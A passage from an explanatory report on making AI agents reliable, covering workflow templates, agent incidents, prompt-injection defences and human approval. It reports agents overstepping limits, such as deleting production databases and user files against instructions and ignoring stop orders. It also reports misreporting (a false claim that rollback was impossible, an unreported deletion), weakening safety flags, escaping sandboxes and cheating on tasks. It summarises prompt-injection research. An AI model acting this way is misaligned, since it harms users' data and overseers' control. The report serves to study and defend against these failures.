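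The count of 167 could be too high or too low. Tang and colleagues put a template in the approval group if even one of its paths included an approval, so some of the 167 also contain paths without one. But the method recognised only specific approval nodes and phrases such as "wait for approval", and searched only the first six nodes after the model, so it could miss an approval with an unusual name or one late in a long workflow. The researchers checked 200 templates by hand, and the results supported the classifications.

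Error handling was more common than approval but mostly basic. About 30% of the templates (1,829) had some, and the researchers could link it to the model's output in at least 684. That count is cautious because the method ignored error handling that came after another tool. Most settings made n8n retry or continue. Of 5,383 nodes with error handling, only 111 stopped the workflow with an explicit error, and 100 started a separate procedure for handling failures.

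Retrying helps when a service times out. Continuing after an error can be worse than stopping, because the next step may receive incomplete data. In 1,575 places, the template's designer had set n8n to produce output even when a step returned nothing. If a refund workflow did this after a failed order lookup, the model might have to write to the customer without knowing what they had bought. None of these settings can detect a plausible wrong answer, because the step that produced it finished normally.

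One of the more careful templates processes invoices that staff upload to the chat service Slack. Software extracts the text, and a Claude model picks out details such as the supplier and the amount due. Code then repairs badly formatted output, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. But if the model misreads the total on a new invoice, the error may pass every check, because the code never compares the extracted total with the original document.

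### How both studies can be right

Pan and colleagues found that people were closely involved in deployed agents, while Tang and colleagues found almost no approval steps. The same system could fit both findings. Suppose the kettle shop's workflow reads a complaint, looks up the order, drafts a reply and saves the draft in Gmail, where an employee reads it and sends it. In the survey, the shop would report an agent that takes four steps before a person intervenes. In the n8n data, the same workflow would probably count as reaching an outside service without human approval, because the approval happens in Gmail and isn't recorded in the workflow file.

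The systems also differ. Professional engineers built the interviewed cases for real users, often in fields where a mistake is expensive. The n8n templates are examples for other people to adapt. A user may add an approval step after copying one, and some templates may never be used for real work. The model's most common job, in 31% of the templates, is writing text such as emails, reports and social media posts, where a mistake usually costs less than in an insurance claim.

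Despite both differences, the studies show that code written beforehand usually determines the main order of steps. Their findings differ on permission, which a designer chooses separately. Someone who connects a typical template to real accounts gets the fixed steps but no approval step before the model's output reaches a customer. Whether that matters depends on the job, which the template's author can't know in advance.

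### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's own researchers hand over much larger pieces of work to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how they use these agents and how well the agents perform. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

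Success depended heavily on the kind of work, so a single average for "research tasks" would be misleading. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. A research group could reasonably leave an agent to watch training runs and still supervise it closely when it writes serving code.

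The rise in the success rate since March can't be attributed to better models alone, because OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers have learned to pick suitable tasks, the rate would rise even with the same model. The figures would understate how much the agents have improved if researchers have instead become more ambitious.

An agent's task can also succeed with human help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in that report left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, such a chart would show 50% success, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated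 its method for the November comparison, so the figures from the two reports are hard to combine.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can be worthwhile in research, although a shop couldn't let it handle refunds alone. The researcher chose the task, can usually recognise a bad result, and can step in or start again. Failed attempts still cost money, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices.

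People also still do most of the high-level planning. According to eWeek, such planning was a small part of the agents' work in the period OpenAI covered in September, and much of the rest was coding, running evaluations, fixing research infrastructure and monitoring. The agents have a lot of freedom within a task, but researchers mostly decide which tasks are worth doing.

Success rates don't measure damage either. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI described in an October incident report two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

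### Salesforce's move towards fixed rules

Salesforce, which sells business software, has publicly moved its agent product, Agentforce, towards fixed rules. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (October 2025) described Agent Script, a new programming language for Agentforce meant to allow "more determinism and more control". Sabastian Niles, the company's president and chief legal officer, said customers could combine generative AI's creativity with more predictable actions.

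Salesforce executives soon became more openly critical of language models, as Holmes and McLaughlin reported in The Information in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore specific instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

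The investor site Longport, which summarises the same reporting, adds two specific examples. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said that models began to leave out instructions when given more than eight. The home security company Vivint, which uses Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent didn't, for no clear reason. Vivint and Salesforce then added "deterministic triggers", ordinary code that sends the survey every time.

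Vivint's fix is convincing because sending the survey required no judgement. It was supposed to go out after every conversation, so letting the model decide could only introduce mistakes. The trigger doesn't improve the conversation, and it isn't evidence that Vivint should also script the agent's replies. Krishnaprasad's limit of eight instructions is an executive's observation about 2025 models, so a team using a newer model should test how many instructions that model can follow before splitting up a prompt.

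Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce considers it an oversimplification to say it has lost faith in language models. The Vivint case supports Salesforce, since the model still talks to customers and code has taken over one step that the model kept missing. Salesforce also has a commercial interest in how people describe the change, because it sells both the agents and the rules that control them.

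SWE-agent's return to a plain shell and Anthropic's newer advice to try a single agent first go in the opposite direction. Neither describes a business replacing a working workflow with an autonomous agent, so they are weaker evidence about everyday company practice than Vivint's experience. They also concern a different kind of work. A programmer fixing a bug often can't know the next step until the previous test has failed, while Vivint knew in advance that every conversation would end with a survey.

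## What limits the damage when an agent goes wrong?

Vivint lost little when its agent failed to send a survey. An agent that can delete a database or pay out money can do far more harm in one step, and a higher average success rate doesn't limit how bad that step can be. The dependable limits are outside the model, in the credentials it receives, the systems it can reach and the ways people can reverse its actions. In several recent incidents, an agent broke a rule that existed only as text in its context, and an ordinary technical safeguard could have prevented or reversed the damage.

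### Deletions at Replit, PocketOS and in a full inbox

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, because the agent could still reach the production database from its development environment. Separate databases for development and production would have prevented the deletion, and Replit introduced them afterwards, along with better rollback and a planning-only mode.

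The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. People recovering from an agent's mistake should therefore check their options themselves.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post written before the data was recovered. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, which took one request and nine seconds.

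The agent's instructions prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes this as a ban on destructive commands in general, but the quoted words mention only git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Broader wording would have covered other destructive commands, but the agent could still have run them. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real cause.

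Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the company hadn't made the right choice obvious. According to The Daily WTF, even the narrowest token allowed every action within one environment, so a token for changing production domains could still have deleted production data. PocketOS needed either a token limited to domain changes, which Railway didn't offer, or a place to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it.

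A delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and recovered all of PocketOS's data. Before the recovery, PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

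In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the personal agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. In a post quoted by Willison, she says this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness shortened the conversation history and lost her instruction to wait. The agent kept going despite repeated orders to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, so it doesn't establish how many she lost.

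Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make with read access alone. Her orders to stop reached the model as more input text. A stop button should end the program that runs the agent's loop, so that it works regardless of the model's output.

### What each limit leaves open

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that answers delivery questions for the kettle shop doesn't need refund credentials. Least privilege can't stop an agent from misusing access it does need, so an agent that pays refunds can still pay the wrong customer. It also fails if an agent with a shell can find a broader credential elsewhere, as PocketOS's agent did.

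An agent limited to predefined tools can still use one on the wrong target. Abdelwahab, who recommends Railway's own MCP server, therefore goes too far in claiming that its predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The server's other safeguards are more convincing. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach, and the resulting short-lived tokens don't stay on disk.

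Read-only access stops an agent from changing records, but the agent can still reveal confidential information or give bad advice. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot for businesses that gave illegal advice and gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people.

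In a dry run, the harness shows what an action would do without taking it. Before refunding a recalled kettle, the shop's program could list all forty orders and the total, and code could compare the list with the manufacturer's recall notice. Railway similarly collects changes to a project so users can review them before they take effect. A dry run helps only if a person or a program checks the result, and even then the records may change before the real run.

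A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. Without one, an agent told to work on a separate copy of the files can still damage the originals. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although it was told to modify only a test copy, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). The cause was a Windows directory junction, a folder that leads to another location. A sandbox that excluded the original files, or made them read-only, would have protected them.

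A sandbox around local files can't protect data held elsewhere if the agent has network access and a working credential. The sandbox also has to hide anything the agent shouldn't read, such as the grading scripts that shell agents found in Mak and colleagues' study. Sandboxes can also fail, and agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped supposedly secure test environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #79*).

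Spending and rate caps limit how much harm repeated actions can do. The shop's $100 limit applies to each refund, so an agent could still pay a hundred of them. A daily limit of $1,000, enforced in the payment code, would cap the loss at $1,000 a day until somebody noticed the problem. It would also interrupt legitimate work. A recall that required forty $40 refunds would come to $1,600, so staff would have to raise the limit for that day.

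Caps work best against fast, repetitive mistakes. Claude Code deleted an average of about 466 files a second, so a limit of 100 deletions per task would have stopped it almost immediately. Such a cap would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in one request. Small unauthorised actions can also stay under a cap. Rabanser and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It spent $31.43 on groceries without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required.

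Backups limit the damage only if the agent can't access them. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross reports that he recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't access. At PocketOS, by contrast, deleting the volume also made its backups look unavailable. Railway could still restore the data, but Crane didn't know that when he had to get his customers working again.

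Princeton University's response argues that rollback and undo matter most where an agent acts without human review. Somebody still has to notice the mistake before the undo period ends, for example within 48 hours. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Paying a refund only once

Suppose the payment service refunds $40 on order K-4821, but its reply never reaches the shop. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the refund went through. Retrying could pay the customer twice, as with the dropped MCP connections described earlier, but giving up would leave the customer unpaid if the refund had failed.

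The shop's existing check on the order's remaining balance may not catch the second refund. Suppose the order cost $80 and the shop records a $40 refund only after the payment service replies. If the reply is lost, the shop's records still show no refund, so a second $40 refund passes the check.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments. It is a unique label for one intended payment, and the payment service stores it with the payment's result. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the stored result without moving any money.

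| Step | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| First call | Pays $40, but the reply is lost | Pays $40 and stores the result, but the reply is lost |
| Second call | Pays another $40 | Finds the key and returns the stored result |
| Customer receives | $80 | $40 |

The key must stay the same for every attempt at one refund and differ between refunds. A random key generated on each call won't work because it changes with each attempt, as does MCP's request ID. A key made from the order number and the amount can be the same for two different refunds. If a customer returned two $40 kettles from one order on different days, the service would treat the second refund as a repeat of the first.

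The model shouldn't supply the key either, since it could change it or lose it when the harness shortens the history. The shop can use the number of the customer's confirmation, which it records when the customer presses the button described earlier:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason):
    consent = session.confirmation
    if consent is None or not consent.matches(order_id, amount):
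        return error("The customer has not confirmed this refund.")
    earlier = payments.find(key=consent.id)
    if earlier is not None:
        return earlier
    # The earlier checks on the order, date and amount go here.
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, reason,
                           idempotency_key=consent.id)
```

The function looks for an earlier result before it checks the order. Otherwise, a retry might fail the balance check because the refund had already gone through, and the agent would tell the customer that the shop had refused. The payment service also needs the key, because two calls arriving together could both find no earlier result.

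Keys also make larger jobs safe to restart. For the recall, each key could combine the recall number with an order number. If the program crashed after 25 of the 40 refunds, the shop could rerun the whole job and it would pay only the remaining 15 customers. Without keys, a full restart could pay out an extra $1,000.

Some services delete old keys after a while, and others don't support keys at all. In either case, the refund function should check with the service whether the payment exists before trying again. Neither the keys nor this check will catch a refund that was wrong in the first place, because a new confirmation for the wrong order produces a new, valid key.

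### Why models confuse instructions with data

None of the failures above needed an attacker. Prompt injection lets an attacker choose what the agent does wrong, and it works because a language model receives its instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens.

Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. For example, a program can send a database a fixed query and, separately, the name a customer typed, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Model providers mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these sources different authority. But the marks are tokens too, and models follow them only because of training. This can't guarantee that a sentence from a web page won't influence the model's next action once it is in the context.

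Deleting every instruction from the data wouldn't work either, because agents often have to act on requests they read. "Please refund my kettle" is an instruction in a customer's message, and the shop wants the agent to respond to it. Whether the agent should obey depends on who wrote the request and what that person is entitled to, and the agent can't determine this from the words alone.

Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but they have often failed against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations.

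Attackers can also keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. This is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass. A defence that looks strong in a single test may therefore be inadequate for an agent that reads thousands of messages.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

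*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) assumes that some injections will fool the model. It argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

In one of their six patterns, the model writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose an employee at the kettle shop asks an agent to answer new delivery questions. The model plans to read each message, look up the order, check its delivery status and send a reply. The harness then allows only those steps. A message can't trigger a refund, because the plan contains no call to `issue_refund`.

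The message can still affect the planned steps. It could lead the agent to look up the wrong order or write something false in the reply. The shop can reduce this risk with narrow tools, such as a reply tool that always writes to the customer who opened the case and an order tool that returns only that customer's orders.

Other patterns restrict what a model can output after reading untrusted text. A separate model call without tools could read each message and return only one of a few categories, such as "late" or "damaged". An attacker might cause the model to return the wrong category but couldn't pass new instructions to the rest of the system.

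These patterns give up some of the flexibility that makes autonomous agents useful. If the agent finds that a parcel has gone to an old address, a plan written in advance may have no step for correcting the mistake. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with case studies but don't measure how many tasks an agent could no longer complete under each pattern.

The shop's ordinary refund workflow already has a fixed plan, because programmers wrote its steps before any customer's message arrived. That fixed plan is a stronger argument for workflows than the mixed evidence on their success rates. But the refund branch includes a payment, so the checks inside `issue_refund` still have to block refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them.

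### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a customer's invoice to the address given in the customer's message. Sending the invoice is part of the plan, but an impostor could have written the message and supplied their own address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, also records where each value came from. It works in four steps:

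1. A first model reads only the user's request and writes a program that carries it out.
2. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second model with no access to tools extracts it.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who is allowed to see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies written in code.

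For the invoice, the policy could allow any address from the shop's own records but require approval for one taken from a message. The interpreter would then stop the call to the impostor's address even if both models treated the message as genuine.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.

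The guarantee covers only what the policies forbid. If the shop's policy didn't cover invoices, the interpreter would let them through. CaMeL can't ensure that the extracted information is true, so a dishonest message can still produce a misleading summary. It also treats the first model's program as trusted, so a policy or a missing permission has to stop an agent that decides by itself to delete a volume, as PocketOS's did.

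Later work suggests that this protection reduces performance much more when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally has to see the screen before it can choose where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for different situations. This design kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, while CaMeL kept about 92% of the undefended agent's performance on AgentDojo. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison is rough. Typed tools probably make planning in advance easier because each call returns a known type of data. Untrusted content on the screen can still influence which branch the agent follows.

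### Compromised tool servers

A tool server can be the source of an injection, because its tool descriptions and results go into the model's context. The operator may be malicious, or somebody may have taken over an honest operator's server. Dhamsania (2026) explains in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that once the agent trusts what one server returns, that server can influence later calls to uncompromised servers. A courier's server with no access to payments could therefore affect what the agent asks the shop's refund server to do.

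Stricter login rules in MCP help establish who is calling a server, but not whether the server's answers are honest. Dhamsania cites tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when an agent used five MCP servers. He takes the figure from another company's blog and doesn't describe the attacks or the agent's defences, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate of the risk for a typical agent with five servers.

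Microsoft's guidance, which Dhamsania summarises, recommends a registry that automates the comparison of saved and current tool definitions described earlier. The registry would still miss a server that changed its behaviour but not its tool definitions.

Narrow, short-lived tokens limit what a compromised server can do with the access it already has. Microsoft uses them even for internal traffic. Dhamsania also recommends that servers fetch credentials as needed instead of keeping them in memory from startup, because an administrator can't reliably withdraw a credential that a running program has stored.

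The kettle shop could isolate the agent from the courier's server. A separate program would query the server about a parcel and pass on only "in transit", "delivered" or "lost". The server could still wrongly report a delivered parcel as lost, and the customer might get an undeserved refund. But it couldn't send the agent new instructions, and the refund function would still enforce the order's limit.

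### The choice of model also matters

Limits outside the model reduce the damage a bad decision can do. The choice of model affects how often such decisions occur, and current models differ widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates among the 20 models were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

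Cheating here includes fooling the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A benchmark that checked only for free space would have counted the run as a success.

The smaller differences are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate may be close to Astra's. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. But the rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent handling routine refunds may have fewer opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan pays for its public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

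Cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same provider. Rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. A company therefore has to repeat its tests for each new model, even if it stays with the same provider.

Written instructions can also reduce cheating, but *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that even the strictest prompt only cut the rate on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%. Choosing a leading model doesn't remove the need for technical limits either. PocketOS lost its database while using Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane describes as the most capable model available.

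A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model resists prompt injection. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the most resistant to injection. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, though an attack apparently counted as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. If so, and if the attempts were independent, a single attempt would have succeeded about 17% of the time. The kettle shop's agent reads messages from strangers all day, so the shop should compare models on both tests.

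## When does human approval make an agent more reliable?

Credentials, caps and backups limit damage, but a person can often catch errors that these controls can't, such as refunding a customer who wanted a replacement. How often people check an agent's work varies widely. Most of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, while under 3% of the public n8n templates included an approval step. A human check makes an agent more reliable only if the person notices a mistake while there is still time to prevent or reverse it. In experiments, people often miss mistakes, so it matters which decisions they review and what information they see.

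### Four kinds of human check

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits for coding agents in advance, plan with them, watch them work and review the results. Limits set in advance work without anybody watching. The other three, along with approval of individual actions, each put a person in a position to catch different mistakes. For the cracked kettle:

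| Human check | Mistake it can catch | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A $400 refund for a $40 kettle, before the shop pays | The agent never sends the reply |
| Approving the plan | The plan includes a refund, but the customer wants a replacement | The agent later picks the wrong order |
| Reviewing the finished case | The reply promises a refund that the agent never issued | None in principle, but the money may already be gone |
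| Watching, with the power to interrupt | The agent starts refunding every order the customer ever placed | A single wrong payment that takes a second |

At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching could hardly have stopped it.

An approval request can also leave out what the person needs to know. `issue_refund("K-4821", 40, "damaged")` looks the same whether or not K-4821 is the order with the cracked kettle. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a similar example from coding, where a request to run `python3 setup.py` seems routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of mishandled files in that study. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). A useful request for the kettle shop would show the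 customer's message beside the order and the amount. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether the user can undo the action.

### A simple calculation

If an agent makes mistakes at rate $e$ and reviewers miss a share $m$ of them, the rate of mistakes that get through is

$$e \times m.$$

If an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those mistakes, 0.6% of all refunds will go out wrong. But the share they miss may rise as approval requests increase, because people stop reading them.

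The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Of these, 100 are payments that the shop can't easily recover, and the other 900 are reversible steps such as drafting a reply. The agent gets 2% of each kind wrong. Staff miss 80% of its mistakes when they approve every action and 30% when they approve only payments.

| | Approve all 1,000 actions | Approve only the 100 payments |
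|---|---|---|
| Share of mistakes that staff miss | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong payments that get through | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Other mistakes that get through | 14.4 | 18 |

Requiring approval only for payments lets through more mistakes in total than requiring it for every action, but fewer of the expensive ones. That advantage depends entirely on staff paying closer attention when they have fewer decisions to make. If they missed 30% of mistakes either way, requiring approval for every action would let through the same 0.6 wrong payments and only 5.4 other mistakes, but staff would have to make ten times as many decisions.

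Few actions may need approval under such a rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that customers' agents had taken through the company's API, and classified 0.8% as irreversible. Claude made these classifications from limited context, so the figure is rough. Irreversible actions can also be hard to identify in advance, as PocketOS found with Railway's API.

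### Approval fatigue

People seem to pay less attention as requests accumulate, but they may miss most dangerous actions even at the start. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so $m$ rose from about 83% to 95%. Cutting the number of requests would therefore have helped only a little.

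The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and they might have been more careful at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Its usage data are consistent with habitual approval but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be right if nearly all the commands are safe. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans more often need changing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

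People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the request. This group blocked 53.9%, so fewer requests didn't lead to better decisions. With only 18 actions and sessions averaging about 11 minutes, however, fatigue had little time to develop.

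A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because people may have welcomed some of the extra help. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels.

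Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the results suggest that warnings about risk won't make people read requests.

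### Finding mistakes in finished work

Reviewing a finished result gives a person more time and context, but a convincing mistake is still easy to miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

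In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, but many of these checks couldn't have exposed the problem. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but didn't recognise it in five of them. The kettle shop could therefore give reviewers specific checks, such as comparing the amount promised in the reply with the amount paid.

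A clearer display may increase confidence more than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. The participants judged 73% correctly with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and 77% with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, a difference of two judgements out of 48. They found errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7 on average, up from 3.6).

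### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does before it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

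That is plausible, but experienced users may also be trying harder tasks that need more correction. The data don't show how many mistakes users caught or missed. Software also suits this kind of supervision, because developers can test a change and reverse it before release. Staff at the kettle shop would often notice a wrong refund only after it had been paid.

An automated reviewer can check every action without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In a harder test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user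 wanted. In those missed cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic reports that its auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000, so it interrupts people far less than manual approval does. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations in this mode lead to an interruption. Both companies are describing their own products. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure.

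### When should an agent ask?

An agent can also decide for itself when to involve a person, and MCP lets a tool pause for the answer. This works well only if the agent's confidence is lower on the cases it is about to get wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together as

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h,$$

where $c$ is the share of cases the agent handles alone, $a$ is its success rate on those cases, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly.

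Suppose the shop's agent would get 80% of refunds right on its own, and it refers 20% of cases to staff, who always resolve them correctly. If its confidence doesn't predict its errors, the referrals are effectively random and $R = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 = 84\%$. If it refers exactly the cases it would have got wrong, $R$ is 100%. If staff resolve only 75% of referred cases correctly, random referrals lower $R$ to 79%, below the 80% the agent would reach without referring any, while perfectly chosen referrals still raise it to 95%.

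Chatrath and colleagues applied this method to 750 audits of hospital records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Two agents with almost the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of staff time, although the results depend on an assumption about how well the reviewers perform. On some tests, including the one by Nadgir and colleagues, agents' confidence was no better than guessing at separating successes from failures, so using it to choose which cases to refer to humans would be close to choosing at random.

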